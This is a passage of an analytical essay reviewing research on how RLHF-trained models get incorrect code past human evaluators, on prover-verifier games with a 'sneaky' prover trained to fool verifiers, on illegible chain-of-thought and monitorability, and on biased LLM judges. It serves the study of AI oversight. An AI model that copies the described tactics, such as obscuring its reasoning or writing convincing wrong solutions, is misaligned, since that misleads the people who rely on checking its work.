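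People often check code by running it, even when nobody mentions difficulty. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of scientists who program, found that 52.8% checked AI-written code by running it and 19.4% by reading it. Only 2.8% mentioned a proper set of tests.

Running a program can be a better way to check it than reading it. In the live-programming study, some participants had a tool that displayed the values inside a program as it ran. All six failures to judge a suggestion properly came from people without the tool. Wen and colleagues' evaluators ran into trouble because they relied on a handful of simple tests, and the training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests.

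That makes it hard to say how much the tangled code mattered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator has a 40% chance of finding the error in a wrong program by reading it and, if reading fails, a 50% chance of finding it by testing. The evaluator then accepts 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of wrong programs. If tangled code lowers the chance of finding the error by reading to 4%, acceptance rises to 0.96 × 0.5 = 48%. But if the code stays just as readable and training lowers the chance of finding the error by testing to 20%, acceptance also rises to 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. The real acceptance rates, 29.6% before training and 47.9% after, are consistent with either explanation or a mixture of the two.

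The trained programs also contained fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Without those errors, a wrong program would be harder to catch even if it were easy to read. To isolate the effect of readability, researchers could tidy the wrong programs without changing what they do, then show some evaluators the tidied versions and others the originals.

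### Missed errors, not admiration

The figures suggest that evaluators accepted more of the incorrect programs because they missed the errors, not because complicated code impressed them. If they had been giving credit for difficulty, they should have accepted more of the correct programs too, but a calculation from the same figures shows that they didn't.

Approvals are made up of correct programs accepted and wrong programs accepted. Mistakes are made up of correct programs rejected and wrong programs accepted. Subtracting one from the other removes the wrong programs:

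approvals − mistakes = correct programs accepted − correct programs rejected

After the training, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points and their error rate by 14.4. The difference between the two rates hardly changed, and neither did the share of programs that were correct. Evaluators must therefore have accepted correct programs about as often as before, and nearly all the extra approvals went to incorrect ones.

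If about half the answers to the reading questions were correct, the same subtraction gives a rise of about two points in the acceptance of correct answers with the Chatbot Arena reward, and a fall of about ten with the other reward. There is no sign that people gave credit for difficulty, though a loss of trust in programs they could not read could have cancelled it out in these totals.

The evaluators' confidence also suggests that they were not in awe of the code. When they wrongly accepted one of the trained model's programs, they mostly said they were 75% sure rather than certain. The pay scheme discouraged this caution, though they may not have worked that out. Someone who thought a program 60% likely to be correct would earn $5.80 on average by claiming certainty and only $3.20 by claiming to be 75% sure. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme did not reward honest probabilities.

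The model could not have learned to write tangled programs from evaluators' admiration, because its training reward came only from two automatic tests. The tangled code was a by-product of something else in the training.

### Stories cut short

That something else may have been a technical limit. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the reading task with the original code as a first step towards building on the experiment. As before, the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

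The code turned out to cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions. It judged that 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples lacked it. GPT-4o answered over 90% of the questions correctly when given the whole story, so these estimates are probably not far off.

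The reward model did not receive the story. It scored the argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so it could not check the argument or determine the right answer. The model being trained usually couldn't determine the answer either, which left it little to improve except how convincing its argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward and gave both models the full story. The original Llama 2 could not take in such long texts, so they used Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering and revised the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

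They made these changes together, so they ran one more version with the new model and instructions but with the same text missing as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the full story mattered. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for it. The choice of model or the instructions must have played some part, and they did not have the computing budget to find out which.

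They acknowledge other gaps in their evidence. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often the arguments from the corrected training would have fooled people. A model can become more accurate and still give more persuasive arguments for its wrong answers. They also did not repeat the programming training or rerun the reading task with the other reward model, though that model had the same blind spot.

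Chandna and colleagues think two limits in the training may have made the programs denser and harder for people to check. The first limited each program to 384 tokens. A program that ran over could lose its ending and fail, so compact code would have been safer, and leaving out helper functions is one way to save space. The training code also cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions, which might have encouraged programs to handle cases that the missing text could have contained. But Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits accounted for most of the effect on the evaluators.

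The results from the model trained on true correctness somewhat support that last judgment. That model presumably had the same limits, yet its wrong programs fooled people far less often. If the limits were the main reason people were fooled, its wrong programs should have fooled them nearly as often. Comparing the number of helper functions in the two models' programs would be a simple further check.

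### The reply and what survives

In their reply, published with the forum version of the critique, the original researchers say that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, meant to simulate weak supervision, and that they never prompted the models to deceive people or rewarded them for doing so. They say that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, and that common training software cuts texts short. They also argue that hiding the story from the reward model was realistic, because people in a hurry can't check every answer against a long article.

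The reply has some merit, since a 5,000-token passage takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read and the evaluators had three minutes. But they could at least search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The reply is even weaker on the other half of the problem, because a developer may have to accept hurried judges but would have little reason to train a model on questions it cannot answer. The paper had also presented its method as standard RLHF and, according to Chandna and colleagues, mentioned neither restriction.

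The reading results are therefore weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does. They are better evidence about an extreme case, where neither the model nor the judge has the facts, so training can only improve persuasion. That case could become more realistic if AI systems take on work that their judges cannot check, though a capable system would usually still have the facts.

The programming result is better supported. Its reward measured something real, most of the problem descriptions were complete, and the people who accepted the wrong programs could run them. It is good evidence that a model trained to pass the checks people usually make can get more incorrect work past them. It is much weaker evidence that training on approval makes programs unreadable, because it comes from one small model under a tight length limit, with a reward that ignored readability. Chandna and colleagues accept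 that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

### Readability in other training

Training might have made the programs simpler if people had judged them by taste. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) lists low complexity, brevity and efficiency among the qualities people want in code, and treats low complexity as a target for preference training. The paper assumes this preference rather than establishing it, but few programmers would disagree.

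Developers can train models to write more readable text. *RephQA* (2025) rewarded a model for readable answers to public-health questions, and its best method cut their reading grade level by an average of 41.4%. However, accuracy often fell because the simpler answers lost some of the content, so a judge might follow such an answer easily and still be misled.

Ordinary preference training may push prose slightly towards a more learned vocabulary. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared a Llama model before and after this training and found that words like "nuanced" and "underscore" became far more common in its scientific prose. They then showed people pairs of research abstracts, and people chose the version with more of these favoured words 52.4% of the time.

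Juzek and Ward suggest that people skimming unfamiliar text may take such words as a sign of quality, which would be a mild form of credit for sounding expert. The preference was only 2.4 points, though, even with pairs deliberately picked for their large differences. In their main test, they treat 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. A second analysis allows for this, and its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the preference could easily be chance. Abstracts containing "nuanced" did worse than the ones they were paired with.

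Other training has made answers emptier rather than harder to read. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but it also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and unverified claims. Such answers may be easy to read but difficult to check, because they contain few definite claims.

Evidence about the readability of code is thin despite the amount of research. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found that only 70 had measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. A method that made programs faster or safer could therefore have made them harder to read without anyone noticing. The review also found that automatic measures of quality are easy to game. When models revised their code in response to an automatic checker, it found fewer faults, but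 an AI judge rated the code lower.

Kadam cites a benchmark in which code by AI agents was 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473 open-source projects. But when Kadam tested thirteen current models, the more capable ones wrote code that was easier to maintain. Those models differ in far more than their preference training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training on their code. It is still evidence against the idea that code inevitably becomes harder to follow as models improve.

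## Correct mathematics that people could not check

Wen and colleagues trained their models on rewards that stood in for human approval, but output can also become unreadable when the reward has nothing to do with approval. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for right answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions became harder for people to check.

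In one of these problems, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The model has to work out the father's age, which is 45.

### Right answers, unreadable solutions

During training, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one and gave a reward if they matched. The rest of the solution didn't affect the reward, apart from a small penalty for straying from the original model's output. The model began to solve each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer. Eventually, most of what it wrote was unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

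Kirchner and colleagues then gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. The contractors took longer to judge the trained model's solutions than the original model's and made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, which is where a supervisor is most needed.

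Length may explain some of this. The instructions acknowledged that contractors might not have time to read everything, so a long solution would have been harder to judge even if it was clear. Most adults could also solve these problems in a few minutes. Because the contractors were short of time rather than ability, they are an imperfect stand-in for people supervising a system that knows more than they do.

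### Did the judges lean towards acceptance?

The paper reports how often the contractors were right, but not how often they accepted correct and incorrect solutions. Each contractor saw about equal numbers of both. If *a* is the share of correct solutions they accepted and *f* is their false positive rate, then

accuracy = ½*a* + ½(1 − *f*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *f*)

An accuracy of 70% could therefore come from lenient judges who accept 90% of correct solutions and 50% of incorrect ones, or from strict judges who accept 50% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. We can't tell from the published figures which kind the contractors were.

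They do tell us something about credit for difficulty, though. If unreadable text had simply impressed the contractors, *a* and *f* would have risen by about the same amount, and accuracy would have stayed the same. Since accuracy fell, the contractors probably became worse at telling right from wrong, whether or not they were also impressed. (The exception would be if they already accepted nearly every correct solution. Any extra acceptances would then go mostly to incorrect ones, and accuracy would fall.)

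Some of the contractors' errors may also have been rejections of solutions with the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, but they told contractors to judge the whole solution. A contractor who rejected a garbled argument with the right answer would have followed the instructions and, it seems, been marked wrong. The instructions did ask for leniency about language. The sample task includes a solution that states that "the pink frog is a green toad" and then reaches the right total weight for some animals.

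### A small verifier and a prover with two roles

To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues adapted an earlier idea called a *prover-verifier game*. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be right. The prover's task is to write solutions that the verifier accepts, which must be correct in its helpful role and incorrect in its sneaky role. If the verifier learns to reject the sneaky solutions, the helpful ones should have to be easy to check.

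Two conditions define success. Let π(*x*) be the prover's solution to problem *x*, let correct(*x*, *z*) be 1 if solution *z* has the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's score from 0 to 1. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions:

for every *x*: correct(*x*, π(*x*)) = *v*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1

*Soundness* means that no prover π′ of the same kind can get a wrong answer accepted:

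for every π′ and every *x*: if correct(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0, then *v*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0

Soundness means that the verifier never accepts a wrong solution, even from a prover that is trying to deceive it. Kirchner and colleagues prove that both conditions hold at an equilibrium of the game in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can. But the proof assumes that the prover can produce any solution, and real training is not guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium. In practice, the researchers aimed for a helpful prover that was usually right and a verifier that was hard to fool.

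Training alternates between the two models. In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, on problems with known answers. The prover then trains in both roles against that verifier, on a separate set of problems. The next verifier's training data includes the new prover's solutions, so a trick that worked in one round should stop working in the next. Both models restart from their original state each round, and only the verifier's training data changes.

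The prover's reward depends on its role, whether its answer is right and how convincing the verifier finds the solution. Let *V*′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch. Let *c* be 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let *h* be 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. Then

reward = *c* × *h* × *V*′ if *V*′ is above zero, and −1 otherwise

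Take two of the solutions that OpenAI published for the problem about Shawna's father. The helpful one multiplies 3 by 3 to get Shawna's age and then by 5 to get 45. The sneaky one multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. Suppose, with invented scores, that a batch contains just these two solutions and the verifier gives 1.4 to one and 0.6 to the other. The average is 1.0, so *V*′ is 0.4 for the more convincing solution and −0.4 for the less convincing one. The rewards are as follows:

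| Solution | Role | Verifier prefers 45 | Verifier prefers 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (right) | Helpful | 0.4 | −1 |
| 75 (wrong) | Helpful | −1 | −0.4 |
| 45 (right) | Sneaky | −0.4 | −1 |
| 75 (wrong) | Sneaky | −1 | 0.4 |

The helpful prover earns a reward when the verifier prefers the right answer. The sneaky prover earns one only when the verifier prefers the wrong answer, and its solution then goes into the next verifier's training data.

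The last column also shows that when the verifier is fooled, even the helpful prover loses less for the convincing wrong solution than for the unconvincing right one. This departs from the proof, which requires the right solution to earn more. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule because putting persuasion first worked better in practice. When they put correctness first instead, the two roles soon developed different styles. They suspect the verifier could then tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones by style, without learning to check the mathematics.

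### The legibility tax

The helpful prover became much better at mathematics over the rounds of training, and contractors judged its solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end they could check its solutions about as well as the original model's, so the training preserved that model's legibility but did not improve on it.

The helpful prover also became more accurate, but its solutions did not become harder to check. This makes it less likely that harder problems explain the earlier result. The problems left for contractors to judge might have been harder because Kirchner and colleagues left out those for which they found only right or only wrong solutions, and a more accurate model gets more of the easy problems right every time.

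According to OpenAI, the helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as that of the model trained purely for right answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%. The *legibility tax* is the accuracy that developers give up to get output that others can check, in this case about 20 percentage points. A developer competing on accuracy might not accept that loss. Kirchner and colleagues think their own estimate of the loss may be too high, because they made the model use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it.

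The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. One of its early solutions to the Shawna problem gives 5 times 9 as 36, which is easier to spot than the later confusion over whose age is a multiple of whose. Kirchner and colleagues also report that contractors got worse at recognising sneaky solutions as training went on. Nearly all of these solutions were wrong, so this would mean a rising false positive rate. This is the paper's only hint about which way judges err, and it suggests that they missed errors more than that they gave credit for difficulty, because the later solutions were more coherent than the early ones.

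But this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers consider potentially flawed. Only ten contractors took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could explain the decline, though practice can't, because it should have made them better at spotting mistakes. The paper's abstract reports the decline without mentioning this problem. The same pilot tested a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, which is closer to ordinary RLHF, and found no significant change in how well people judged its solutions.

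The method also depends on the size of the verifier. Training was similar when the verifier's initial training had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover's, but it became unstable at a ten-thousandth. One solution to the Shawna problem from that unstable run contains repeated promises to introduce "useful notations" and "useful naming conventions", then concludes that the answer is 385 dollars. Training against a verifier that is too weak can apparently produce something like Dr Fox's lecture, though the paper doesn't show that the padding raised the verifier's score.

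A verifier as large as the prover did not work well either. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings. If the small verifier is supposed to stand in for a person, the failure with a verifier much smaller than the prover is more worrying, because a very capable system may be too far ahead of any verifier whose limits resemble ours.

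The experiments covered only one set of fairly easy problems, and every problem needed a known answer. Supervisors often won't have answers for the work they most need help checking. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on problems with known answers will also make solutions to other problems legible, but they didn't test this.

### A separate translator

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the prover's work between two models. They trained the *solver* only for right answers and then left it unchanged. They trained a second model, the *translator*, to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a verifier could check them. The translator has to keep the solver's answer in its faithful role, but in its sneaky role it gets the correct answer and has to argue for a different one.

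This limits completeness to cases where the answer is right. The verifier has to accept the translator's solution in those cases, but the system can still count as checkable if the solver makes mistakes. Soundness is mostly unchanged.

Kim and Lee used small, old models, with Llama 2 as solver and translator and a smaller Qwen2 model as verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the results were as follows:

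| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept nearly all of the solver's accuracy, which is unsurprising because its instructions included the solver's final answer and told it to end with that answer. The ordinary game may also have done unusually badly. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version of it did not let the prover reason before writing its solution, which could have lowered its accuracy.

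Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translator's solutions easier to check. They report that the rewrites generally became shorter and better structured, but in their own example the translator dropped a necessary step. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total. The translator's first version calculates 3 × 42 = 126, then adds 42 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, its version calculates 126 and then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's final version has the same steps but gives the answer as 126. The missing step is easy to fill in here, but in a difficult proof, leaving out the step that decides between two answers would make the text much less useful to a judge.

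The solver got 43% of the test problems wrong, and the faithful translator is supposed to keep those wrong answers too. Kim and Lee's reward penalises the translator for making a wrong answer more convincing than average, but it also deducts a fixed 2 points for an unconvincing rewrite. Because they compared only four rewrites at a time, the penalty for a convincing one is always less than 2. The translator therefore still scores higher by making the solver's wrong answers at least slightly convincing, and the verifier has to catch them.

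The closest test on people used summaries of a model's reasoning rather than trained translations. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues had 559 people solve ten logic problems with an AI system's help. Those who saw a summary of its reasoning did about as well as those who saw only its answer. The readable summaries apparently didn't help people solve the problems, though judging someone else's solution is a different task.

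### Reasoning in scrambled words

Many newer models write out their reasoning, often at great length, before they answer. Developers train this reasoning largely on whether the final answer is right, the same kind of reward that made the solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' study unreadable. Researchers want to read the reasoning because it may reveal that a model is making a mistake or planning something it shouldn't. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates two requirements for this: the text must be easy to follow (legibility) and contain all the reasoning the model needed (coverage). The final solution to the library problem is legible but lacks coverage.

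Some of OpenAI's models have written reasoning that fails the first requirement. According to the forum post *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models, found snippets such as "parted disclaim marinade" in reasoning that led to readable answers. OpenAI doesn't publish its models' full reasoning, so outside researchers have looked for the same behaviour in models they can run themselves.

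In 2025, Arun Jose reported that several of these models, including DeepSeek's R1, often wrote illegible reasoning on difficult science questions. An AI judge gave 29.4% of R1's reasoning an illegibility score above 7. But many companies host R1, and not all of them set it up properly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's code using a different company's copy of R1. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no score was above 5.

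The more readable copy also got fewer answers wrong, 28.8% compared with 40.3% for Jose's copy. On the questions where Jose's copy had been least legible, the more readable copy got 48% wrong and Jose's got 78% wrong. This suggests that much of the gibberish came from a faulty setup rather than from anything R1 had learned. Jose found the argument convincing and accepted that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports a separate attempt to reproduce the R1 result, which also failed to find the garbled text. It also reports that AI judges disagreed about legibility, and that a judge could mark reasoning down for switching languages even when the reasoning made sense.

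It is still unclear whether unreadable reasoning helps a model. Jose also cut off the reasoning of another model, QwQ-32B, where it became illegible, and accuracy fell. The illegible part may have been useful, but the cut also removed any readable reasoning that came later. When Jose generated 100 answers to each of 100 questions, legibility had little overall relationship with accuracy, although greater legibility went with better answers on some questions and worse ones on others. Jose also points out that unreadable text could be better than no text but worse than readable text. If so, nostalgebraist's comparison doesn't rule out that the gibberish helped.

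Another company's faulty setup can't explain the OpenAI snippets. OpenAI's o3 may have found a more efficient language than English. A contributor to *The unintelligibility is ours* doubts this, because o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and there would be little reason to repeat a word in an efficient language. The contributor thinks o3's language drifted because nothing in its training rewarded it for writing like a person. That would fit what happened with Kirchner and colleagues' model, but neither explanation has been tested properly on o3, which is no longer a current model.

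Reasoning can also be grammatical but of little use to a weaker judge. For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models. They showed two much weaker models progressively longer parts of each piece and recorded how often those models then reached the right answer. In mathematics and logic, reasoning that helped them more also tended to be easier for weak models to verify. This tendency was weaker for questions that depended on facts.

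Roytburg and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that the best-performing models rank lowest on this measure. The correlation between a model's accuracy and how much its reasoning helped was −0.35, which could easily be chance with only 12 models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and ranked near the bottom, but Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's R1, which wrote long, repetitive reasoning, were also among the most accurate and ranked first and third. A weaker model may need steps that a stronger one can skip, so making reasoning shorter won't necessarily make it easier to check.

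People don't seem to admire this sort of reasoning. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate reasoning about simple questions, such as where someone worked while also employed at a certain university. Each person saw one of four kinds of reasoning, including R1's own and short, correct steps generated by fixed rules. The ratings, out of 5, were as follows:

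| Statement or question | R1's reasoning | Short, correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.72 |
| The reasoning fits the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.31 |

Yet in three of the four models that Bhambri and colleagues tested, training on R1's reasoning produced the most accurate answers, and training on the short, correct steps produced the least accurate.

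The third row of the table is the most relevant to credit for difficulty. People who found the reasoning hard to follow also thought it fitted the facts less well, as research on processing fluency would predict. But they had the facts in front of them, and R1's reasoning may really have fitted them less well. They could see that a question about someone's employer did not need such a difficult answer.

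## AI judges that reward text they do not understand

People gave tangled reasoning lower marks when they could see that the question was simple. LLM judges, rather than people, now evaluate much AI output. Developers use them to rank chatbots, filter answers, compare research proposals and supply rewards in training. A language model will return a score for almost any text, even meaningless text, so one way to test these judges is to give them nonsense.

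### A walk in the rain

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, began with three plain sentences: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He rewrote them many times, adding words related to the body, film noir and technology until the text meant almost nothing. One of the most extreme versions includes the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". (The eschaton is the end of the world in Christian theology.) He asked OpenAI's models to rate the literary quality of each version out of 10.

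The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* reports that the models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even when they reasoned before answering. Heilig published his first such experiment in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, and by March 2026 he had tested models up to GPT-5.4. OpenAI has since released newer models.

Length probably doesn't explain the ratings, since the plain text has 14 words and the extreme version has 17. Deference to the source doesn't seem to explain them either. Haverals and Martin found that AI judges readily changed their choices when an author's name changed, but Heilig's sentences don't appear to have come with one.

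It is harder to say whether the models were giving credit for difficulty. The Star gives no scores, so we don't know how much higher the nonsense was rated. The plain text it beat was three flat sentences about a man in the rain, which have little literary merit, and plenty of readers might prefer an odd image to none. People likewise rated pseudo-profound sentences above mundane remarks, but below plainly worded motivational quotations. Heilig's result would be more worrying if his nonsense also outscored a good plain passage.

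In another test, closer to what supervisors do, he added nonsense to an argument and asked GPT to evaluate the argument. The nonsense sometimes made the model's response more favourable and sometimes less. Gibberish makes an argument a worse piece of writing, so a lower rating is easy to defend, but a higher one is not. If the model had simply been giving credit for difficulty, though, the nonsense should always have helped. The mixed result suggests that style affects how the model evaluates reasoning, in a direction that depends on the wording.

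Heilig later noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and suspected that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them. It could also have been trained on his published account. In either case, a low score for those phrases would no longer show how the model treats nonsense it has never seen.

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher of AI at Cambridge who was not involved in the research, agreed that the effect can bypass a model's judgment, but doubted that people are very different. Some evidence supports him, since crowdworkers also gave higher ratings to chatbot answers that seemed complex. The best test of his objection would be to show Heilig's sentences to people. Even if people turned out to be just as susceptible, one editor's weakness for grand language affects only the papers that editor reads, while a journal that uses a language model to review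 submissions applies the same weakness to all of them. Shevlin gave such journals as an example of a process "ripe for exploitation".

Other evidence suggests that difficult words alone do little to raise AI judges' ratings. In *What is Good*, Moëll (2026) asked reasoning models to rate writing and then damaged the texts in various ways. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the ratings by only 0.41 points, give or take 0.46, so the true effect could be zero. Damaging the structure lowered them by 2.8 points, and removing the author's voice lowered them by 2.3. If difficult words alone raised ratings much, simplifying them should have had a larger effect.

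Both results could be right. Besides changing the vocabulary, Heilig's rewriting turned complete sentences into fragments and replaced a flat voice with a theatrical one, and the models may have been rewarding the voice. Asking the models for their reasons may not settle this, because Moëll found that the reasons models gave did not always match the scores they gave.

### The same answers in 23 languages

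It is hard to prove that a rating for literary quality is too high, but easier to show that a judge has made an error when it gives the same content different scores. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) used questions and answers from a standard test for AI judges, which professional translators had put into 22 languages besides English. Four LLM judges rated the answers from 1 to 5. Four reward models also scored them, and the researchers converted those scores to a common scale on which zero is each model's average.

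A consistent judge would give an answer about the same score in every language. These are the average scores for seven of them:

| Language | LLM judges (1 to 5) | Reward models (common scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The LLM judges scored Hindi text half a point higher than Italian text. M-Prometheus, the only one of the eight evaluators trained to work in many languages, still scored Hindi higher, giving ordinary chat answers an average of 3.75 in Hindi and 2.59 in Italian.

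Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. Zhou and colleagues estimated how much text each language has from its share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and calculated the rank correlation between that share and the scores. A correlation of −1 would mean that the order by score was exactly the reverse of the order by web text. The correlation was −0.81 for the reward models and between −0.58 and −0.73 for two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B showed this bias even though it reasoned before scoring.

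The pattern has exceptions, and the languages are not especially obscure. The researchers classify Hindi, Arabic and Persian as high-resource languages, and none of the 23 as low-resource. Indonesian, which they place in the middle, got one of the lowest scores from the reward models. The writing system may also matter. The five languages that the reward models scored highest were Greek, Hebrew, Arabic, Hindi and Ukrainian, none of which uses the Latin alphabet, but Chinese, which doesn't use it either, scored near the bottom.

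The LLM judges also received their instructions in the language they were judging. A phrase describing a "good" answer might set a lower standard in Hindi than in Italian, which could explain some of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because the reward models received no such instructions and still favoured many of the same languages.

### Why the usual test misses the shift

Developers usually check an AI judge by its *pairwise accuracy*. They give it two answers to the same question, one of which is known to be better, and count how often it gives that one the higher score. This test cannot detect a bonus that applies to both answers. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the scores the answers deserve and *b* is the bonus for the language, then

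(*s*₁ + *b*) − (*s*₂ + *b*) = *s*₁ − *s*₂

For example, a judge might give the better of two answers 4.0 and the worse one 3.0 in English, but 4.5 and 3.5 in Hindi. The ranking is right in both languages, but a developer who keeps every answer that scores above 3.2 will keep the worse answer only in Hindi.

Zhou and colleagues set a single pass mark for each evaluator and type of question, so that about half of the answers passed. For the reward models, the share that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. The difference could reach 34 points even when pairwise accuracy was above 95%.

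The paper describes accuracy above 90% as normal for these evaluators, but in its detailed results only one of the eight averaged more than 90%, and accuracy sometimes fell sharply. A reward model called URM picked the better answer in 97% of the English chat pairs but only 56% of the Hebrew ones, little better than guessing. Yet it gave chat answers a higher average score in Hebrew (1.56) than in English (0.71), so it was rewarding text that it apparently did not understand.

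Zhou and colleagues scored only the worse answer from each pair, because scores for the better answers varied less. URM's high scores in Hebrew could therefore be due to undetected errors, and don't necessarily mean that difficulty raised the scores.

Scores for the better answers would help settle this, since credit for difficulty should raise those too. URM's low accuracy in Hebrew suggests it couldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones and may have given both middling scores. Another reward model, BTRM, seems more likely to have given credit for difficulty. It scored Arabic chat answers well above English ones (1.21 against 0.58) but still picked the better answer in 97% of the Arabic pairs, almost as often as in English. The simplest explanation is that it gave the better Arabic answers higher scores too.

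### Does uncertainty raise the score?

Zhou and colleagues suspect that the judges score generously because they are uncertain. A model trained on a vast amount of English has learned what a good English answer looks like, and may score every English answer against that standard. Its standard may be looser in a language it has learned less well. On this account, the high scores come from leniency rather than from treating unfamiliar text as impressive.

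To measure uncertainty, the researchers calculated how much each answer surprised the model. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The total surprise of an answer with *T* tokens is

surprise = −(log *P*₁ + log *P*₂ + … + log *P*_T)

where each *P* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with a probability of 50% adds about 0.7 to the total, and one with a probability of 1% adds about 4.6. Since every version of an answer has the same content, a higher total should mean that the model finds the language harder. The languages with the highest totals did tend to get the highest reward scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

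Total surprise may partly reflect the number of tokens, though, because models split text in less familiar languages into more tokens. Surprise per token was nearly the same in all 23 languages, while total surprise was 2.6 times as high in the most surprising language as in the least. Most of the variation between languages therefore comes from the number of tokens, and a judge that merely favoured text with more tokens could produce the same correlation.

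The researchers partly answered this objection with measures that don't use token probabilities. For instance, they had two of the LLM judges evaluate each answer five times and measured how much the judgments disagreed. Both judges gave higher scores in the languages where their judgments were less consistent, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.65.

Uncertainty doesn't explain the whole bias. After Zhou and colleagues adjusted for total surprise, an answer's language still helped predict its score from every reward model. Within a single language, the relationship often reversed, and chat answers with higher surprise tended to score lower.

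A small invented example shows how surprise can go with higher scores across languages and lower scores within each one:

| Answer | Surprise | Score |
|---|---|---|
| English, first answer | 100 | 3.2 |
| English, second answer | 200 | 3.0 |
| Hindi, first answer | 250 | 3.7 |
| Hindi, second answer | 500 | 3.5 |

In each language, the more surprising answer gets the lower score. But the Hindi answers are more surprising on average than the English ones, and still score higher. A judge that behaved like this would be raising scores for Hindi as a whole while lowering them for the more surprising Hindi answers. However, the real answers within a language also differed in content, so the surprising ones may have scored lower because they were worse.

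### Judges that prefer familiar text

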